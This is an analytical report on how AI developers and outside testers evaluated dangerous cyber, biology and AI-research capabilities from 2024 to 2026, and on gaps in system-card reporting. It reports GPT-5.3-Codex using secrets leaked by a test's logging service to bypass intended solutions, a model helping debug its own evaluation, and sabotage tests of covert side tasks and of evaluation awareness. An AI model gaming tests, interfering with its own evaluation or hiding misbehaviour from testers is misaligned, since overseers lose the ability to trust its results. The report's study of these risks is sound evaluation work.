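OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High for cyber capability. It first applied the High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule this out because the model had passed all three tests.

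| Model | Cyber rating | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Not stated | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 87% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | 90% | 12 of 15 |

On the CTFs, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI explained that the older model had lacked the "operational consistency" required for High, which OpenAI tests with CVE-Bench. It ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102. If the older model failed this test, chance could easily have decided whether each model passed. The text of the card does not give the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the older model failed.

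The Cyber Range shows a larger improvement, but much of it comes from new scenarios. OpenAI added four, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of them while the older Codex models solved none. On the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine. One new scenario did reveal an important difference, since earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them a key piece of information and GPT-5.3-Codex found it on its own.

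GPT-5.3-Codex also found secrets exposed by the test's logging service and used them to bypass the intended solutions to two scenarios. OpenAI called this behaviour realistic but unintended, and it is close to the skill that OpenAI wants a hacking test to measure. After OpenAI repaired both scenarios, the model solved one in the intended way and failed the other.

Irregular's results gave less reason for concern. GPT-5.3-Codex solved no challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. In two of Irregular's three other categories, it scored below GPT-5.2-Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, although the two models ran in different scaffolds. Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex with a generous budget, so weak elicitation is a less likely explanation for the low scores than it was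 for GPT-5.

OpenAI's tests and Irregular's therefore supported different conclusions, and OpenAI acted on the more worrying one. This precautionary High classification may have overstated what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. Under OpenAI's policy, it required stronger safeguards, such as identity checks for people who often use the model for high-risk security work. OpenAI also requires protection against a High model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company, partly because such a model might compromise OpenAI's infrastructure.

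### Astra and the Critical threshold

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests, based on preliminary results and expert judgment. It did not publish scores with the announcement. OpenAI had assessed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

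OpenAI had settled on a Critical rating by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made about GPT-5.3-Codex and needs stronger evidence.

Irregular tested the new model on CyScenarioBench and on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates.

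| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra is clearly much better than Sol. Scores on CyScenarioBench rose from zero with GPT-5.3-Codex to 59% in about seven months, assuming Irregular did not change the test. But a Critical rating requires success against many hardened systems, and Astra did not solve any Elite challenge. These results alone would fit a very strong High model about as well as a Critical one.

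The difficulty labels are also an imperfect guide to model performance. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Challenges that are difficult for people may not be difficult for a model, so Astra's failures on the Elite challenges might not mean that it is far from solving them.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several developers on simulated corporate networks. These tests are closer to a whole attack than a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is, since the model has to get from one machine to the next without instructions. Until late 2026, AISI's networks had a route for the model to find. They were also easier to attack than a well-protected company's network would be. AISI noted that they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced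 no penalty for setting off alerts.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

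*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The new checkpoint also completed a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, which is better evidence that it had improved. A verdict based on the first checkpoint might therefore have been out of date almost immediately.

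AISI responded to such results by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI published the outcome on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

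| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its networks before.

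These scores are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded only 75% of the time would have about a 3% chance of completing 12 runs in a row. But all the runs were on the same network, Zero Energy, so they are better evidence of how reliably the models can break into that network than of how many others they could break into.

Several test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. There were no active defenders, and AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Getting a first foothold can be a difficult part of an attack, so the error may have removed some of the work the designers meant to test. But if Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why Sol failed every time and the newer models did not.

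AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Switching them off is the right way to measure capability, but a member of the public would have to get past them first. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% could still matter to an attacker who keeps trying.

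AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The models attacked a hardened target and found their own way through it, as the definition of Critical requires. However, they did so in a simulation, with a head start and no one trying to stop them, and they attacked only one company network, while the definition requires "many" critical systems. Together with Irregular's results, the evidence makes the Critical rating reasonable but does not quite establish it.

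Two models have already saturated Zero Energy, so it has lost most of its value as a rule-out evaluation for later models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. The next network would have to include what this one left out, most importantly defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

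## Shortfalls that Anthropic reported in its own evaluations

Outsiders found most of the weaknesses described so far by rerunning a test, comparing two reports or using a model after its release. Anthropic has also reported some of its own. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of its testing rules. By February 2026 it had acknowledged that benchmark tests alone could no longer show that its best model was below an important threshold.

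### The testing rules in 2024

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post from May 2024, summarizes the testing schedule. Anthropic tested a frontier model once it reached four times the compute of the last model tested, even mid-training. It also retested its most capable model every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. The policy called for elicitation close to the company's best, so that tests would not underestimate what someone could do with a stolen model.

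Anthropic built a safety margin into the tests. It defined "red lines", capabilities too dangerous for its existing protections, and "yellow lines", results on easier tests that a model would reach first. If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had stronger protections or new tests showing that the model was still below the red line. In the discussion of the post, an Anthropic employee added that the red lines themselves were set a factor of six in effective compute below real danger. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

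Growth between tests could use up most of that factor. If a model just below a red line grew fourfold before its next test, it would be only a factor of 1.5 from danger. That remaining margin, plus the gap between the yellow and red lines, had to cover any capability that better elicitation might add.

### Claude 3 Opus and the 30% forecast

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) describes the first full test under the policy, in March 2024. Anthropic used a version of Claude 3 Opus that refused less often, and improved its elicitation over several rounds. The model set off none of the warnings. A fuller report, adapted from one for Anthropic's board, included an informal forecast of whether the model would cross a yellow line after three more months of elicitation work without further pretraining.

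| Area | Warning threshold | Result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least half of five tasks, each solved at least one time in ten | Failed at least three tasks | 30% |
| Biology | Non-experts over 25% more accurate than with Google, or a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets | Below both | 30%, for any biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear test |
| Cybersecurity | Success at least one time in five in two of six classes of challenge, plus a judgement by experts | 30% on one task, with substantial hints | 5% |

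Anthropic had reasons to suspect under-elicitation. Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on experimental tests of biological design and on two of four general biomedical question sets. A newer and generally stronger model could be worse at these subjects, but a poor setup is at least as likely. Anthropic also thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the hacking failures.

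The autonomy result also has a statistical weakness. Anthropic sometimes ran fewer than ten trials when the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress. A model with a 10% chance of success on each trial will fail five in a row 59% of the time, so the failures alone couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. The lack of progress within each run was better evidence.

The forecast gave a rough estimate of the chance that *m*, the amount better elicitation could add, was larger than the distance to the next warning. Most system cards don't include such an estimate. The chance of at least one warning would be about 53% if the three areas were independent, and closer to 30% if the same improvements helped in every area at once.

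A reader of the post asked how high such a forecast would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. The employee replied that Anthropic could reasonably continue whatever the probability, because the yellow lines already included a margin and a pause would disrupt other work. The employee added that tying a pause to the forecast would risk "pretty nasty epistemic distortions". The employee's 30% estimate also allowed for uncertainty about which yellow lines the next round would use, so it did not measure elicitation alone.

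The worry about distortion is a good one, because forecasters have a reason to lower their estimates if they know a high one will stop a project. But the rest of the reply depends on the safety margin, and five months later Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin.

### The October 2024 account

Anthropic replaced its policy on 15 October 2024 and published a review of how well it had followed the old one. The review lists four shortfalls, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates.

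| Requirement | Shortfall | Anthropic's assessment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Latest tests finished three days late | The delay improved elicitation | Interval extended to six months |
| Placeholder tasks for autonomy | Different tasks used without a policy update | The new tasks were a stronger test, and the rule was ambiguous | Rule clarified |
| Near-best elicitation | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Low risk of substantial under-elicitation | Systematic tracking of gaps |
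| Sixfold safety margin | Tests in one area not designed to establish it | Minimal risk at present | New policy notes the problem |

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

The three-day delay hardly matters, but the remedy, a longer interval between tests, does. Regular retests were meant to catch improvements made without a new round of pretraining, which the Claude 3 forecast also covered. If the chance of crossing a capability threshold is 30% in three months and stays constant, it reaches 51% in six. Anthropic argued that a longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality elicitation. That could be right, since two poor tests may miss something that one good test would find, but testing less often makes the quality of each test more important.

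The change in autonomy tasks also seems minor. The original tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic considered the new ones a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one reader who checked the old text thought the company's interpretation was basically right, though "a bit confusing".

The missing techniques are a more serious shortfall. Anthropic's examples were chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. Both require few resources. In March 2024, METR (2024) had listed chain-of-thought reasoning among the minimum requirements for testing autonomous abilities, although it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the evaluations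 likely missed "slightly better model performance" and that the models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds.

Anthropic published neither the affected scores nor a comparison with the techniques added, so readers can't check whether "slightly" is accurate. Project Naptime had shown that tools and room to reason can raise a score enormously. The gains on Anthropic's tests may have been much smaller, and would not have brought the scores to the threshold if they were far enough below it. But readers have to take Anthropic's word for both the size of the loss and the distance from the threshold.

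The unproven safety margin matters most, because the margin was meant to compensate for imperfect elicitation. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict with its techniques how far a model was from danger, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this acceptable while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. The shorter public announcement mentions the other three shortfalls but not this one.

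### Saturated tests and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic later admitted that some of its tests had become too easy. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, it warned that confidently ruling out its next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". One of these, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had "roughly reached" the scores it had set in advance as the limit for straightforwardly ruling out AI R&D-4, its capability threshold for AI research. It still concluded that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had also included a survey of internal use, but the survey became much more important once the benchmarks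 no longer settled the question.

According to the card, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future elicitation and scaffolding. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points to a passage in the card's detailed results where three people initially called full automation likely within three months and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

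Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the threshold, for example by imagining a stricter one. Following up with all 16 would have avoided this bias.

The question was also too coarse. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The small sample adds to the doubt. If one in ten of the relevant staff thought the model had crossed the line, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

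Anthropic also published evidence against its own conclusion. On one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic wrote that models with highly effective scaffolding were plausibly close to the threshold, and that some survey respondents thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold would already be enough to reach it. The survey result therefore depends on how good a scaffold respondents expected to have within three months.

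In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's hacking tests, scoring about 100% on one of them when given 30 attempts. In biology, ruling out the next threshold was "less clear" than Anthropic would have liked. The company had only a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and which abilities they would need, partly because it could not access some of the information.

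Anthropic also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software testing it. A misaligned model could in principle have interfered with its own evaluation. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that finding also came from tests. Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

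### From rule-out tests to arguments for safety

Anthropic first responded by no longer relying on the verdict alone. Its policy required a written case for any model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, explaining how the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such reports for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. It had already piloted one for Claude Opus 4, which included reviews by METR and an internal team (Anthropic, 2025). Writing the reports as a precaution makes a mistaken rule-out less harmful.

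Anthropic's policy changed on 24 February 2026. In 2024 Anthropic said it specified in advance which test results would count as dangerous, partly because clear commitments help prevent commercial pressure from loosening standards. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, with a failed test as one piece of evidence. It recognises that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

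A model now also meets the threshold for AI research only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. A model that could do one junior researcher's job would have crossed the old threshold but might be far below the new one. A doubling in the speed of progress is easier to connect to real harm than a benchmark score is, but a company that waits to observe a doubling will recognise it late. The policy therefore also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects.

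Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions. But Anthropic's old tests no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. If it had kept them, it would have had to treat every new model as having crossed the threshold or invent new tests each time. Under the new policy, outsiders have fewer fixed criteria for checking a verdict and must judge the argument for it as a whole.

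Anthropic makes these arguments in periodic Risk Reports covering all its models. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and says Opus 4.6 is "far from" fully automating research. It also says Anthropic hopes to develop new methods as its current ones saturate.

### METR's two reviews

On 12 March 2026, METR published a review of the February report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Opus 4.6 might take on its own initiative (METR, 2026). On 8 May, it published a review of the Risk Report's section on automated research (METR, 2026).

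METR saw much more than the public did. For the sabotage review, it read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the five redactions appropriate and said that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. For the second review, Anthropic also shared the survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and some of its internal monitoring for faster AI progress.

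METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". However, it found very little evidence in the report that set an upper bound on what Opus 4.6 could do alone. It did not think a small survey would reliably catch new dangerous abilities, and it recommended more rigorous tests to rule them out, which it still considered feasible. METR's other main disagreement with Anthropic was about alignment tests, whose results could be misleading if the model recognised that it was being tested.

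In the sabotage report, Anthropic also said it had elicited the model so poorly on one test that it had no confidence in the results. The model was supposed to misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. The report gave no score, but when METR asked, Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. Disclosing the poor elicitation was good practice, because a reader who saw only the low score might have found it reassuring.

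Anthropic may have overstated Opus 4.6's ability to secretly complete a harmful side task. It called the test result an approximate upper bound with the best possible elicitation, but METR expected further training to raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

METR's second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is more critical. METR again agrees that the risk is very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The main problem was the survey. METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and it thought the survey's title and wording might encourage reassuring answers.

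METR also found a counting error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had contacted never answered the question directly. The accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the point from an updated version of its review.

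One missing answer would probably not have changed the verdict, but METR also thought the Risk Report's argument overlooked a possibility that the new policy covers. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone. Models might, for example, do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. A survey about replacing a junior employee is therefore weak evidence on the wider risk.

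METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of what had happened since the launch. METR's own evaluations had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The reviews therefore support Anthropic's conclusion more than the process it used to reach it.

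Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both reviews but did not. METR hopes to end this arrangement. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about the model's training, and made no redactions in the other review. Anthropic had also revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's draft, so METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

Under the new policy, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic may request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

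### How much credit an admission deserves

Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures. Outsiders could not have learned from a score that a test lacked chain-of-thought prompting, or that a model had helped debug its own evaluation. Anthropic published these problems even though critics could use them against it, and a company that wanted only to look safe could have left them out.

These facts also show that outsiders can check little for themselves. The missing techniques were already in an internal report. In 2024, Anthropic's board received notes from an internal team on possible under-elicitation of Claude 3 Opus, and the US Department of Commerce received a summary. Other readers had to wait for Anthropic to decide what to publish. Outsiders noticed the disputed RE-Bench score only because METR had published its own result for the same model.

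A company can also admit only the problems it has noticed, and it usually gives its own estimate of how much they matter. The survey is the best available check on those estimates. Anthropic reported the saturated tests and the five worrying first answers, but its summary was more favourable than the answers justified. The error became known because METR could ask questions. Anthropic's admissions are therefore good evidence that the problems existed, but weaker evidence that they were minor.

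OpenAI and Google have made narrower admissions about individual tests, such as OpenAI's correction of a biology test for gpt-oss and Google DeepMind's recalculation of an AI research score. Neither company appears to have published a review of its compliance with its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2024. Anthropic's longer list of known faults is therefore poor evidence that its tests were worse.

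## What system cards disclose about elicitation, 2024 to 2026

Readers found out only through Anthropic's review of its own compliance that some of its tests lacked basic prompting techniques. They usually have only the system card, so their ability to judge its conclusions depends on how fully it describes the tests. In August 2025, a group of researchers proposed a standard for these descriptions, and three of the researchers then compared leading system cards with it.

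### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its eight authors, most of whom worked at METR, SecureBio, GovAI or Stanford, built on a 2024 checklist by Righetti and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks.

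STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that a capability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were and who graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version was tested, with which safeguards and methods |
| Performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
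| Baselines | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only when people grade the answers and others only when a model does. A test earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version.

To earn half a point on the first elicitation item, a developer must state whether it tested the version it released and which safeguards were active. For the full point, a developer that tested only other versions must also estimate how much their capabilities differ from those of the released model. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to label the o1 scores that came from an earlier checkpoint.

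The second item covers refusals and filters. The developer must list the safeguards that were on during each test and state whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried, or explain why they didn't need to.

The third item covers how testers drew out the model's abilities. The minimum is to list, for each test, how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and scaffold it had. Full credit requires much more detail, including the limits on time or tokens and the data used for any fine-tuning.

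A criterion in the performance group also helps readers judge elicitation by calling for results under different setups, or a statement that the developer did not try others. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and keeps the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first score would not know that *m*, the amount better elicitation could add, was at least 16 points.

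Under STREAM, developers can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. They get no credit for information published elsewhere, such as human scores in a benchmark's original paper. This is sensible, because few readers will collect the pieces themselves, but an item missing from a report may still be public. STREAM also assesses only the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get a perfect score.

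### The audit of three reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's o3 report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report and the June 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report. All three predate the standard, so the companies could not have followed it. The auditors chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to compare, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its testing.

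Two analysts independently judged most of the tests against each criterion. All three auditors then discussed the judgments and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The auditors sent each company's safety team a summary and invited objections before finalising the results. All three had helped write STREAM, so they had a stake in showing it was useful, but they published their reasons for each judgment.

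They give these counts for individual tests. For Claude and Gemini, the counts are the highest that any test in the report reached.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Finding errors in published protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selected LAB-Bench tasks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, and a set of questions related to weapons of mass destruction | 5 of 19 (26%) |

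The counts include criteria that a report met only partly, which earn half a point under STREAM's scoring. If OpenAI had met all 11 of its criteria only partly, it would score 5.5 out of 20.

Companies often left out the kind of information a rival had already published. When the auditors took the best example of each criterion from any report, they found 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly met and eight fully met. A company could therefore have gone from about half the criteria to 70% by copying its competitors' best practices. On the virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but left out human scores, which the other two companies reported without confidence intervals.

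No report earned even partial credit on the other seven criteria, which included example questions, elicitation methods, and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. A basic list of prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding would have earned half a point for elicitation methods, but no report included one for any test.

The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic described a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required looking up facts or planning. A high score would be more worrying if they required planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed, which would reveal little and could not spoil the whole test.

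The missing conditions for a higher rating matter more for the verdict. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher rating. OpenAI used thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may want to use its judgment, so they ask only for an indicative, revisable set of results that would signal more risk than expected. This answers the objection that no formula can replace expert judgment.

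The audit covers three documents from one season, one area of risk and one kind of test. It leaves out laboratory trials and open-ended testing by experts, and the auditors acknowledge that others might score some items differently. The audit is good evidence of what these reports omitted, but it can't show whether reporting on hacking tests was better or whether later cards improved. The auditors' impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

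A separate comparison ranked the companies in a similar order. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed tools and numbers of attempts for several tests and had tested helpful-only versions of their models. It found no mention of any of this from Google DeepMind or Meta. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not neutral about the industry, but it did not help write STREAM.

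### Late and missing cards

In early 2025, critics also complained about cards that arrived late or not at all. OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a short model card on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a card.

Google said its March release of Gemini was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate card. OpenAI wrote in the Deep Research card that it had done its safety testing before the launch. The dispute over Gemini continued into August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

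Google's reason is weak because calling a release experimental does not limit what people can do with it. For Deep Research, testing before launch protected users, but outsiders still had to wait three weeks to check the results. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 is better, because a weaker model may not need to take a test that a stronger one has safely passed. But OpenAI should show in writing that the new model is weaker in the ways that matter.

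OpenAI later did this for Terra and Luna, the smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. It tested whether the largest model, Sol, could break into well-protected software, and applied the result to Terra and Luna because they had scored lower on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges. The argument takes two sentences, so a similar one for GPT-4.1 would not have needed much space.

Other companies disclosed even less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose descriptions of their tests are under debate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the flagship models of seven companies in July 2025. It credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on biology and chemistry and Google DeepMind with a moderate level, and it found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. The institute's page on elicitation lists no reported tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek,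 xAI or Zhipu AI.

### Six items in the earlier and later cards

A reader needs at least six facts to judge whether a low score is due to the model or the test: the version tested, the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts, the budget, how long outside testers had, and what result would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) differ from earlier cards on most of these.

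| Item | Cards from 2024 and 2025 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | o1: some scores from an unlabelled earlier checkpoint. o3 and Claude Opus 4: helpful-only versions included. Gemini 2.5 Pro: not mentioned | Astra: ordinary and helpful-only scores given separately for most tests of Critical biology | Better |
| Tools and scaffold | o3 and Claude Opus 4: named for several tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro: not mentioned | Named for most hacking and biological design tests | Better |
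| Attempts | o3: 12 per hacking challenge. Claude Opus 4: 30 | Given for several hacking tests, but not in the text on the biology question sets | Little change |
| Budget | No full account for the biology tests of o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scores shown against tokens used, with time limits for one hacking test | Better for hacking |
| Outside testers' time | o1-preview: exact dates for METR | No dates for SecureBio or the UK AI Security Institute | Worse |
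| Result that would change the verdict | Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4: thresholds for individual tests. o3: thresholds kept internal | Thresholds for each biology test, but no rule for mixed results | Better, but incomplete |

OpenAI gradually became clearer about which model versions its results came from. After the dispute over o1, it marked which o3-mini results came from a near-final checkpoint. For GPT-5, it ran the final rounds of safety testing on the version it released, according to the November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In the GPT-5.6 card, it reported SecureBio's best scores from any version, which hid the effect of refusals. Two months later, the Astra card specified that SecureBio's knowledge scores came from an ordinary pre-release checkpoint and excluded refused questions.

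Separate scores are useful because a helpful-only version isn't always the more capable one. On the test of mutations in the SHP2 protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test of how well coronaviruses enter animal cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. Both versions scored far below the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so the choice of version did not affect the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the o1 card, where the version with safeguards did better on two tests of chemical or biological ability.

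The new information about budgets can help readers estimate *m*. For the ExploitGym hacking test, OpenAI plotted the success rate against the number of tokens the model produced, with limits of two and six hours. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the model would probably do better with a larger budget. A flat curve suggests that more tokens alone would not help, although a better scaffold still might.

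This level of detail is unusual. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds and checked whether each came with basic settings such as the token limit and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside group reported, developers supplied 0.0% of these settings and outside groups 16.6%. The data came largely from leaderboards and automated records, so they may omit settings that developers described only in long documents. Few of these benchmarks test for dangerous capabilities, but the comparison suggests that the settings needed to repeat a test are rarely published for any kind of benchmark.

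System cards have improved less in reporting the number of attempts. OpenAI ran the CVE-Bench hacking test three times and ExploitBench five times per problem, but its descriptions of the four biology question sets don't give a number of runs. The GPT-5.6 card gives Sol's success rate on Irregular's hard hacking challenges as 5%, while Irregular's later comparison with Astra puts the same model at 17%. Irregular may have changed the challenges or given the model more time, but readers can't tell because the card's text gives no number of attempts or token limit for these challenges.

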